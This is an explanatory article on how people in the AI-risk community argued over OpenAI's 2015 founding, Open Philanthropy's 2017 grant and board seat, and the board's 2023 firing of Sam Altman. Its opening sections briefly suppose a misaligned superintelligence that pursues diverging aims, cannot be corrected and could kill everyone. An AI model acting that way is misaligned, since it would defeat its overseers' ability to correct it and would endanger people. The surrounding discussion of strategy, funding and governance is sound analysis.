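# Defenses of OpenAI's founding by people worried about AI risk

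## How OpenAI began and why AI-risk critics condemned it

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. A group of researchers and technology investors launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, saying that advanced AI could do great good or great damage. Many people who shared that worry about damage came to regard the launch as a disaster. Others in the same circles defended the founding, or at least defended funding, influencing or working at OpenAI once it existed.

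Those circles, often called the AI-risk community, consist of researchers, funders and writers who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of them are involved in the web forum LessWrong and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

### The launch

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were OpenAI's co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever directed research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Altman had begun discussing the idea months earlier at a dinner in Menlo Park, California. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever came, as did Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, researchers who later became known for their work on AI safety.

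*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the announcement of December 11, listed seven more founding members. The donors were Altman, Brockman and Musk; the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel; and the organizations Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

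Being a nonprofit was central to OpenAI's pitch. OpenAI said that with no shareholders to reward, it could aim at whatever was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." It argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI acknowledged that such an AI could do enormous harm "if built or used incorrectly," but its announcement contained no plan for preventing that harm.

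OpenAI's plans for openness were less clear than its name suggests. Higginbotham (2015), covering the launch for *Fortune*, reported that any advances would be publicly available. OpenAI had promised something weaker. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents it obtained. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely," but the version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible." The difference matters for judging the original policy, because a promise to share what is safe leaves room to withhold the rest.

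In 2015 the clear leader in AI was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's founders were adding a second well-funded contender to the field, and most of the criticism starts from that fact.

### Alignment, timelines and races

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing the aims in directly. A system may pick up aims that match its developers' during training but diverge later. Capabilities research makes systems more powerful. People in the AI-risk community fear that this research will produce a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) before anyone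 knows how to align one, and that nobody will be able to correct a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread that fear. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) describes him as a decision theorist who did not attend high school or college and who helped found the field of alignment. In 2000 he set up the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he started LessWrong.

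Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI. Anything that brings AGI closer "shortens timelines" and leaves fewer years to solve alignment. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Every developer may prefer that they all go slowly but still be unwilling to do so alone.

### Hoffman's dilemma

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) is an early and unusually complete statement of the charge. Hoffman, who was part of the AI-risk community and is not the donor Reid Hoffman, argued that OpenAI did harm whether the methods it and DeepMind were using led toward superintelligence or would stop making progress long before it. He considered both cases because nobody knew which was true.

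If the methods did lead there, DeepMind's comfortable lead would have let it stop to check its work when it thought it might be close to something dangerous. OpenAI's arrival as a credible rival took away that room to pause. Hoffman's point does not require trusting DeepMind, because however dangerous DeepMind was alone, a competitor close behind made it more dangerous.

Hoffman attributed the harm to mutual suspicion. A team that fears its rival will release an unsafe superintelligence has a reason to skip some safety steps and get there first. The rival, which trusts itself more than it trusts the other team, sees the haste and becomes afraid too. It then releases a system that it believes is probably safe but has not finished checking. Hoffman expected alignment to be harder than capabilities, so he thought a hurried team would be more likely to fall short on safety than on power.

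The danger is greatest in what Hoffman called a "fast takeoff," where an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself faster than people can follow, so developers would get only one attempt. Hoffman allowed that if progress stayed smooth even beyond human level, there might be plenty of time to correct mistakes. In that case, a race would be much less deadly.

He thought publication made things worse. DeepMind and OpenAI at least spent something on safety research, but anyone could build on published results, including people who cared nothing for safety. The blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made this argument against openness.

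Hoffman thought it more likely that the methods would stop working well short of superintelligence. In that case, he warmly endorsed publishing them as a public good. But he argued that by presenting short-run capabilities work as a way to reach safe superintelligence, OpenAI drew resources from organizations that studied alignment directly, such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Those resources included money, such as a large grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy had just made to OpenAI, but he was at least as concerned about attention and talent. Someone newly convinced that AI was dangerous and looking for a place to help would find a famous laboratory doing capabilities research before finding a small institute working on alignment.

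Events have largely favored the case Hoffman thought less likely, the race, so the criticism now rests mainly on it. The methods did lead toward general intelligence, and by 2023 TIME was calling OpenAI's GPT-4 one of the most powerful and generally capable AI systems in existence. Few people expected this in 2017. A commenter on Hoffman's essay who had worked at a machine learning startup wrote that the models of the day struggled with fairly simple tasks such as reading comprehension, and that nobody at the firm could imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a superintelligence.

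The race argument depends heavily on assumptions about DeepMind. Hoffman assumed that DeepMind would have stayed well ahead if OpenAI had never existed, and that it would have used its lead to be cautious. He offered little evidence for either assumption beyond DeepMind's investment in safety research. Critics of OpenAI need both to be true, because DeepMind's lead would have offered no protection if someone else had closed it anyway or if Google had used it to get to market sooner.

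Hoffman also reported that he had talked about OpenAI with many people in the AI-risk community. They had often tried to construct the best case for it, but none would say, as their own view, that OpenAI "as conceived" was a good idea. This is a critic's account of private conversations, without names or numbers, and it covers only the original plan. Christiano, a former housemate whom Hoffman praised as one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety, was working at OpenAI at the time, though a person can take such a job without having approved of the plan. The report is still awkward for defenders of the founding because, if it is accurate, OpenAI had no open advocate among the people Hoffman knew who worried most about AI risk, a little over a year after it launched with the declared aim of making AI turn out well.

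### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky's judgment was harsher and rested on a different harm. In an October 2021 Twitter thread about the social standing of billionaires, he wrote that the OpenAI launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival." He said it had replaced a "nascent spirit of cooperation" with a contest over which monkey would get the poison banana. He added that, by comparison, the impact of everything else the people involved had done in their lives was "a rounding error."

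The banana comparison sums up the argument that if nobody knows how to align an AGI, it makes no difference whose comes first, because it will kill its owner along with everyone else. A project to make sure that good people have one, or that everybody does, is then competing for something that nobody should want. Worse, it teaches its competitors to think the same way. Hoffman worried about the pressure that one laboratory put on another. That pressure would ease if OpenAI closed or fell behind, but a change in how a whole field thinks about AGI is harder to reverse.

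Yudkowsky did not say in that thread what the earlier cooperation had consisted of, and readers soon asked. Some doubted that it would have lasted. That doubt is reasonable, because a few researchers being on good terms when AGI looked remote and unprofitable is weak evidence that their employers would have held back once large sums were at stake. But even if the cooperation would have ended anyway, the loss would be smaller rather than zero, because two leading laboratories are harder to coordinate than one, however their staffs feel about each other.

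He has not softened since. In 2025, he said on the podcast of the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that he realized the day OpenAI launched that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this," as quoted by Big Think. He was recalling the event ten years later, so the remark is better evidence of how seriously he means the charge than of whether the charge is true.

His general pessimism makes his view of the launch harder to interpret. TIME reports that in April 2022 he put the chance of human survival at 0%, which raises the question of how much the launch could have worsened such poor odds. But he made that estimate more than six years after the launch, and it does not show how he would have rated the odds if DeepMind had had no rival.

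### Whether the warnings helped to create the laboratories

If founding OpenAI was harmful, the people who persuaded its founders that AI mattered may share some of the blame. Alexander Berger raised this possibility in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Berger was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and led its grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, while a separate team handled AI and other long-term risks. He said that his friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was that it led to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI in general.

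Berger used Nielsen's claim to illustrate the broader problem that people who draw attention to a danger cannot be sure whether they are reducing it or adding to it. He did not say that Nielsen was right, or that faster progress was clearly bad. He suggested that talking a great deal about engineered pandemics might backfire in a similar way, and complained that he had not seen effective altruists grapple with the possibility.

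The history gives Nielsen some support. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety. In OpenAI's case, by Hoffman's account, Musk had found the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom convincing but hoped that a colony on Mars would serve as a refuge. Hassabis, visiting Musk's rocket factory, remarked that the AI would follow people to Mars. Musk then decided that he had to do something about AI itself, which led to OpenAI.

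None of this shows that the laboratories would not have appeared otherwise. "Effective altruism" is also too narrow an explanation, since DeepMind was founded in 2010, before the movement had its name. The older warnings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom are a better explanation. This is uncomfortable because the most severe critic of OpenAI's launch had also helped persuade one of its two chairmen that AI was worth acting on.

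### Four claims a defender might make

The critics attacked several decisions, and a defense of one may not support the others. A defender might claim that it was good to found OpenAI, to adopt its early policy of openness, to fund it in return for influence, or to work there. Here, a decision is good, or net positive, if it lowered the risk of catastrophe on balance compared with what would have happened otherwise. That alternative, called the counterfactual, differs for each claim.

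Judging the founding requires imagining the years after 2015 without OpenAI. DeepMind would have kept its lead or lost it to somebody else. Sutskever and his colleagues would have done their research at other laboratories, and Musk's money would have gone elsewhere, possibly into a different AI company. This is the largest of the four comparisons and the hardest to check, because nearly everything in the later history of AI might have gone differently.

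Judging OpenAI's openness means comparing an OpenAI that publishes its research with one that keeps it private or shares it only with laboratories it trusts. Someone could welcome a second laboratory but object to its publishing. A critic who opposed a second laboratory because of the race might still prefer that it publish, thinking that DeepMind would find an open rival less frightening than a secret one.

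By the time Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the laboratory had a staff, a reputation and $1 billion in pledges. Refusing the grant would not have undone the launch, so the relevant comparison is between OpenAI with that money and the foundation's director on its board, and OpenAI without them. Someone could consistently think that the founding was terrible but the grant was sensible, because a laboratory that was going ahead anyway would be better with a board member who understood the risk. Someone could also approve of the founding but think the money should have gone to MIRI.

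Whether someone should work at OpenAI has to be judged case by case. If a researcher turns down a job there, it goes to another candidate, who may be less able or care less about safety, and the researcher does other work that may be more or less valuable. The answer may also be different for an alignment researcher than for an engineer whose work makes the models more powerful. Good safety research by OpenAI's employees does not show that founding the company was right, since many of them could probably have done the same work at DeepMind.

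All four claims also depend on the date of the judgment. A decision can be reasonable given what people could know when they made it and still turn out badly. When Hoffman wrote against OpenAI more than a year after its launch, he thought its methods would probably never come near superintelligence. Anyone judging the founders' reasoning, rather than the results, has to allow them at least that much uncertainty.

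## Why Open Philanthropy bought a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017

The $30 million grant is easier than OpenAI's founding to judge by what people knew at the time, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons. Most of the money that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant page, published in March 2017, sets out the terms of the grant and the case for it (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, which may partly explain its tactful tone.

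### The terms

OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, where there was promising work to do, and for close analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might bring. He also meant to encourage good basic research, which is not itself safety work. Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's contacts with other groups it funded that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

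OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a general grant and a partnership instead. The change matters to the later dispute because general support could pay for anything, including bigger computers, while a restricted grant would have had to go to safety research, at least on paper. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was then on advancing the state of the art.

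### The case for the partnership

Open Philanthropy believed that very few organizations would matter. It wanted to get close to companies or laboratories outside academia and government that were explicitly trying to build "transformative AI", were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. By "transformative AI" it meant AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit these criteria best. Another laboratory, Vicarious, possibly qualified, but it published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

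Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or perhaps less. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over the outcome than any organization that studied risks without building anything. A funder who thinks AGI is probably far off can still spend heavily on the chance that it is near, if that is where the money would do the most good.

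Open Philanthropy thought influence at a leading laboratory was worth having because it expected such laboratories to determine whether safety researchers had a good place to work and whether other scientists took their subject seriously. It also expected them to help shape policy discussions if transformative AI came within reach. A partner who got OpenAI to take safety seriously might therefore increase safety research elsewhere too, by making it respectable and giving able people a career in it.

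Another reason was that Open Philanthropy found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. Funding one line of research meant betting on one picture of how AI would develop, but a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many futures, because the foundation would understand what was happening and could react. It was willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

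Open Philanthropy correctly judged in 2017 that OpenAI might come to lead the field, which was far from obvious when the laboratory had only a few dozen people. Its argument is much weaker on how one director would change what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy described Karnofsky as an advocate, but an advocate depends on colleagues who are willing to listen. It did not explain what he could do if OpenAI's leaders listened to him and still disagreed, or what would happen to his influence once the three years of payments ended.

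### Money, openness and the tests for renewal

Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the grant's main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, and that the case for the grant "hinges on" those benefits. Defenders often cite this passage, rightly, against the charge that the foundation set out to make OpenAI faster. But Open Philanthropy also wrote there that general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own." It thought more money for OpenAI would probably do some good even without Karnofsky on the board.

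Open Philanthropy did not mention in its published case that the money might bring AGI nearer, a possibility central to the criticism of OpenAI. It almost certainly knew of this concern, because its short list of sources included Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which had raised the danger of a race soon after OpenAI's launch. Open Philanthropy may have thought the effect of its money too small to discuss, or it may have been less worried about speed in general because it expected continuing progress in AI to be good for society on the whole. Either view was defensible in 2017, but readers could not tell which one Open Philanthropy held.

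Open Philanthropy recorded a disagreement with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce risk but might also increase it, for instance if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It added that OpenAI's more recent statements allowed for this possibility and that it knew of no remaining clear disagreement. Open Philanthropy was therefore not endorsing the original policy of openness when it made the grant. It treated the difference in starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership, because two organizations that shared values but were both unsure about strategy could learn from arguing with each other.

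The foundation planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. It set itself three questions to follow up:

- whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking;
- whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups;
- how far the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks of advanced AI.

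Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing those risks, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. The "and/or" made the standard loose, since Open Philanthropy could renew the grant even if OpenAI was doing more harm than good, on the grounds that Karnofsky was improving matters. None of the tests covered whether the money had sped up AI, and Open Philanthropy itself would judge the results.

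### The disclosed relationships

At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories "based in large part" on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were unusually well qualified to judge, but they also worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said it had consulted other AI laboratories and safety organizations too. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised it on the grant to their own employer. It counted existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would make communication easier, but those relationships also made it harder for the foundation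 to assess OpenAI independently.

Some critics came to suspect that OpenAI had influenced Open Philanthropy, rather than the reverse. Daniela Amodei later joined OpenAI, where she and her brother both became vice presidents. One critic compared this to a company giving jobs to relatives of the official who regulates it. Another replied that any attempt at capture looked mutual, since a foundation that wanted OpenAI to be careful would be glad to see safety-minded people promoted there.

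The suspicion is weak as an explanation of why OpenAI promoted the Amodeis, since Dario Amodei led much of its most important research, which is reason enough. The more serious worry, whatever anyone's motives, is that a director has to be ready to oppose management, and that is harder when management employs his housemates and his future wife. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the conflict remained.

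### Hoffman on the price of the seat

Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for $30 million, about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Some observers thought this was a bargain. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that a laboratory with $1 billion had little use for another 3% and must have given up the seat for something else. Hoffman thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a project that made AI safer.

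In his first essay, Hoffman had worried that newcomers would find OpenAI before they found the groups that worked on alignment directly. He thought the grant would make this worse. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and MIRI had received about a sixtieth as much. A newcomer a year later would see OpenAI among the AI safety grants of the funder that effective altruists trusted most. If MIRI and other groups that took Open Philanthropy's money also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer would conclude that the experts agreed.

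Hoffman's readers disputed this in the comments. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, given that it had famous founders and plenty of money and was hiring whomever it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, and charged for it only to have an excuse for refusing everyone else. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true but consistent with his own account. He argued that OpenAI could have invited Karnofsky to come and talk if it had wanted only advice, and that making him a donor and a director also made his support visible.

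Another reader made the more damaging point that OpenAI might not yet have the money it had been pledged, so $30 million could be much more than 3% of what it could actually spend. Hoffman replied that if the grant did substantially enlarge OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organization that made AI more dangerous. If it did not, he argued, what OpenAI received in exchange was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He thought a foundation that wanted to learn about AI safety research could simply fund some.

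Both halves of Hoffman's dilemma include only harms. A harmful expansion or an unearned endorsement might still be worth accepting if Karnofsky's presence changed OpenAI enough, and Hoffman did not try to estimate whether it would. The half about expansion also depends on his earlier argument that OpenAI increased the danger, so it would not persuade anyone who rejected that argument. The half about endorsement is stronger, because even someone who thought well of OpenAI might not want newcomers to mistake a funder's attempt to influence a laboratory for a recommendation to work there.

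One commenter largely accepted Hoffman's reading but could not decide whether the endorsement was bad. The commenter suggested that many capable researchers stayed away from alignment because some of its advocates were combative, so a large grant to a more conventional laboratory might help the subject by making it look worth taking seriously. Open Philanthropy had a similar hope of making safety research more legitimate. On this view, Open Philanthropy improved OpenAI's reputation among people who feared AI, and in return safety research gained some standing among AI developers, though that gain depended on OpenAI continuing to treat safety as important.

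### How much $30 million was to OpenAI

Hoffman's reader was right about the pledges. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) reports that, according to the nonprofit's tax filings, it received only $133.2 million in donations from its inception through 2021. At least one of the announced donors, YC Research, never gave anything. Open Philanthropy gave the $30 million it had promised, paying $10 million a year from 2017 through 2019. That was more than a fifth of the donations the nonprofit received through 2021.

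OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018, according to TechCrunch. Open Philanthropy's first payment would have covered all of the 2017 bill, and its second about a third of the 2018 bill.

The $30 million grant was a significant sum for OpenAI in 2017. In July of that year, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk and Greg Brockman that he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal fight with Musk. Sutskever estimated that the expansion would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. The full grant would have paid for this and left about $12 million, though OpenAI could not have spent it in quite this way because it received the money in installments and had salaries to pay.

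### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

A large contribution makes a difference only if OpenAI could not have replaced it. In March 2023, after someone on an effective altruism forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence, Moskovitz argued that OpenAI could have. TechCrunch quoted one of the comments two months later, which confirms their date and author. After rereading some of the communications from 2016 and discussing the matter with Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%".

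That figure is right, since OpenAI was already running, but it is relevant only to a charge that few informed critics make. Another participant pointed out that critics usually complain that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without Open Philanthropy, because it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms. The participant also wondered why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms.

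Moskovitz replied that seats of this kind were not expensive. Young companies routinely give them to major investors, and want to be on good terms with their investors and boards. As he remembered it, Sam Altman's attitude was that OpenAI would love to have Open Philanthropy along, with "no worries if not," and Altman was not asking for a rescue. Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or the original donors might have given more. He agreed that OpenAI would probably have found a roughly equal investment elsewhere. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed the acceleration of AI, and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to it.

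A third participant thought this made fundraising sound too easy. Frontier research is unpredictable, and a laboratory has to produce something impressive before its money runs out if it wants to attract an investor like Microsoft, which put about $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. Suppose OpenAI is drawing balls from an urn, where a winning ball is a super-impressive AI model. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning, so extra money buys OpenAI more chances to win.

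The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the 30 draws that the grant paid for would have a 26% chance on their own. How much they add depends on how many draws OpenAI could afford without the grant. The middle row below uses roughly what the nonprofit received from everyone else through 2021, and the last row uses the $1 billion that its backers had pledged.

| Money from other donors | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
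|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $103 million | 64.5% | 73.7% | 9.2 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The participant who proposed the urn conceded that the gain would be tiny if OpenAI had access to far more money than the grant. The odds in the table are invented, so the 9.2 points are not an estimate of anything that happened at OpenAI. The example shows that the argument depends on whether the rest of the $1 billion was really available.

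Moskovitz thought that the money pledged to OpenAI should have been available to it, at least in theory, but later accounts show that OpenAI could not draw on the pledges whenever it liked. According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless," promising to cover whatever others did not. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified to having given only $38 million in all. In late 2017, during negotiations over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, Musk withheld his funding, and Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations.

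Moskovitz's main objection to the urn does not depend on the pledges, though. He argued that a laboratory that hasn't found a winning ball can still raise money, but less of it or at a lower valuation. To replace the grant, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million, not $1 billion, on whatever terms it could get, to keep going until it had better results to show. Moskovitz had seen this happen on the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research laboratory for most of its life. Its investors put in money because they were excited by the story and by smaller milestones.

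The example shows that a laboratory can survive on its promise. It does not show that OpenAI would have moved as fast with smaller or later investments, and the critics care about speed. Still, the history of OpenAI's own funding supports Moskovitz fairly well. Reid Hoffman's rescue suggests that cash was short and that somebody was willing to supply it. TechCrunch found that his foundation also invested $50 million in OpenAI's for-profit venture in 2018, and that another $30 million, the same sum as Open Philanthropy's grant, came through a charitable fund that lets donors remain anonymous. A laboratory with Sutskever's reputation would probably have found $10 million a year elsewhere, perhaps after a delay and with some disruption.

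Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed things down has less support. He reasoned that the money let OpenAI wait longer before turning to investors. But OpenAI's leaders were already planning to seek investment when two and a half years of grant payments were still to come. In July 2017, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of that year and a for-profit company from 2018. OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars, more than a charitable grant of this size would supply. The plan was delayed at least partly by a quarrel with Musk, who wanted majority ownership and control. OpenAI rejected his terms in September and did not announce its for-profit arm until March 2019.

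On this evidence, the money itself probably sped OpenAI up a little by saving it some time and trouble in finding other funding. The effect is unlikely to have been large, because OpenAI would soon need hundreds of times as much. Moskovitz had an obvious interest in reaching a similar conclusion, but most of it can be checked against documents he did not write.

His answer is less comfortable for defenders when read alongside Hoffman's dilemma. If OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, and Altman was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy took part, then money was not the main attraction. Moskovitz would say that OpenAI simply wanted good people on its board, as any young company does, while Hoffman would say that it wanted the approval of the funder most likely to object. Both can be true, and an endorsement can speed up a laboratory by persuading talented people to work there, an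 effect that tax filings don't record.

One defender, who thought the grant was quite possibly the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, estimated that people with effective-altruist motives had shortened the time to AGI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. This was a personal guess, higher than the estimates of others the defender had talked to. The defender considered the effect of the money tiny compared with that of these employees, and did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there. But even if Open Philanthropy's endorsement drew only a small share of them to OpenAI, it could have sped up AGI more than the $30 million did.

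## What the board seat achieved, according to defenders and critics

Open Philanthropy justified its grant mainly by what Karnofsky might accomplish as a director, and planned to look for concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Tax filings and announcements show who sat on OpenAI's board and when, but almost nothing about what anyone said there, so defenders and critics have had to argue from a few visible events.

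### The seat from 2017 to 2023

According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky joined the board in March 2017 and was one of six directors at the end of that year. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight. Musk had left, and the newcomers included Reid Hoffman, technology executive Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

In 2021, while Karnofsky was still a director, a senior OpenAI scientist and several colleagues went to the board to try to push Altman out, according to a *New York Times* passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. They failed, and left to start Anthropic, the AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with other former OpenAI employees. By then Karnofsky was married to Daniela. The worry in 2017 had been that he would find it hard to oppose managers who employed people close to him. He was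 no better placed to be impartial once those people had fallen out with the managers.

Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing the conflict of interest that Anthropic created. OpenAI (2021) had announced in September that Helen Toner was joining the board, and Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI." Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now at a Georgetown University research center that Open Philanthropy funded. According to a copy of her Wikipedia article on doc.surf, Karnofsky had invited her to replace him.

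Loeber assumed the board seat was permanent, "bought-and-paid-for" by the grant. A reader pointed out that the agreement with Open Philanthropy covered only three years. Karnofsky could suggest Toner but could not insist on her, and she had no right to choose her own successor. So although Open Philanthropy's influence on the board outlasted the agreement, from 2020 it depended on the goodwill of the other directors.

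On November 17, 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever fired Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Toner later said that Altman had for years made the directors' job difficult by withholding information and, in some cases, "outright lying" to them. She said they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back as chief executive and Toner was off the board.

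Toner's vote mattered because the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, and the other four were the smallest possible majority. If an ally of Altman had held her seat, the vote would have been tied. If the seat had been empty, the remaining three would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman. The grant therefore contributed to the dismissal mainly by keeping a more compliant director out of that seat. Chance also contributed, since Reid Hoffman and two other directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed.

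### Karnofsky's own verdict

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023, ten months before the crisis, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how he thought about the risk that his giving might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky said he did not agree that the grant was net negative, though he added, "but I don't know."

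He accepted the critics' main premise that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have existed. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI was a force for harm. He judged the grant separately, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought this had brought important benefits, though he did not name any decision that his presence had changed.

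People often quote Karnofsky's summing-up of the grant, but the podcast's own transcript is garbled at that point. In it, he says he does *not* see the grant as "one of the better grants we've made" and then, with no connecting words, "not one of the worse ones." He may have meant that it was one of the better grants, or that it was neither among the better nor among the worse. The first reading is more likely, because he had just listed benefits and went on, "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that had not worked out, which makes sense as a contrast only if this grant had. Still, the sentence is too garbled to count as a firm endorsement, and one reader who saw it on a forum that summer concluded that Karnofsky was very uncertain.

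Earlier in the interview, Karnofsky had described his job as finding ten things to do and letting nine of them "fail embarrassingly", on the chance that the tenth would make up for the rest. This is a good defense of a grant whose worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing. It works less well for OpenAI, because critics think the grant may have made a catastrophe more likely, and a success elsewhere would not obviously make up for that. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy tried to be somewhat conservative about negative effects and to study them in advance. Outsiders could not check how well it had done this for the OpenAI grant, because its published case had not discussed whether the money might bring AGI nearer.

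### Greenblatt's trade

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was much less equivocal. In July 2023, Remmelt (2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what had come of early support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a post titled *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* Greenblatt replied that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by how much it improved on what would have happened otherwise. He thought the board seat had made it notably easier to influence OpenAI, at a low cost in dollars, and that one result was a greater emphasis on alignment.

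Nick Laing, another member of the forum, objected that Greenblatt had left out the most important possible harm, that the grant might have sped up the race to build dangerous AI. Laing thought that if the grant had contributed even 0.001% to that speedup, it could still have done much more harm than good.

Greenblatt replied that if the grant made the race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would seem to him "an amazingly good trade." He added that this conclusion was sensitive to the exact figures, and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%.

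The sensitivity is easy to see if the percentages are turned into time. Suppose that AGI would otherwise have been ten years away.

| Share of the ten years lost | Where the figure comes from | Time lost |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.001% | Laing's example of a tiny contribution | 53 minutes |
| 0.1% | a speed-up that Laing guessed would outweigh the 5% | 3.7 days |
| 5% to 30% | Greenblatt's guess about staff with effective-altruist motives | 6 months to 3 years |

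Almost any improvement in OpenAI's safety work would be worth bringing AGI forward by 53 minutes. But his estimate of how far these employees had brought it forward, in the last row, is at least 5,000 times as large. The grant accounts for only part of that speedup, since by his account it was not what brought most of them to OpenAI.

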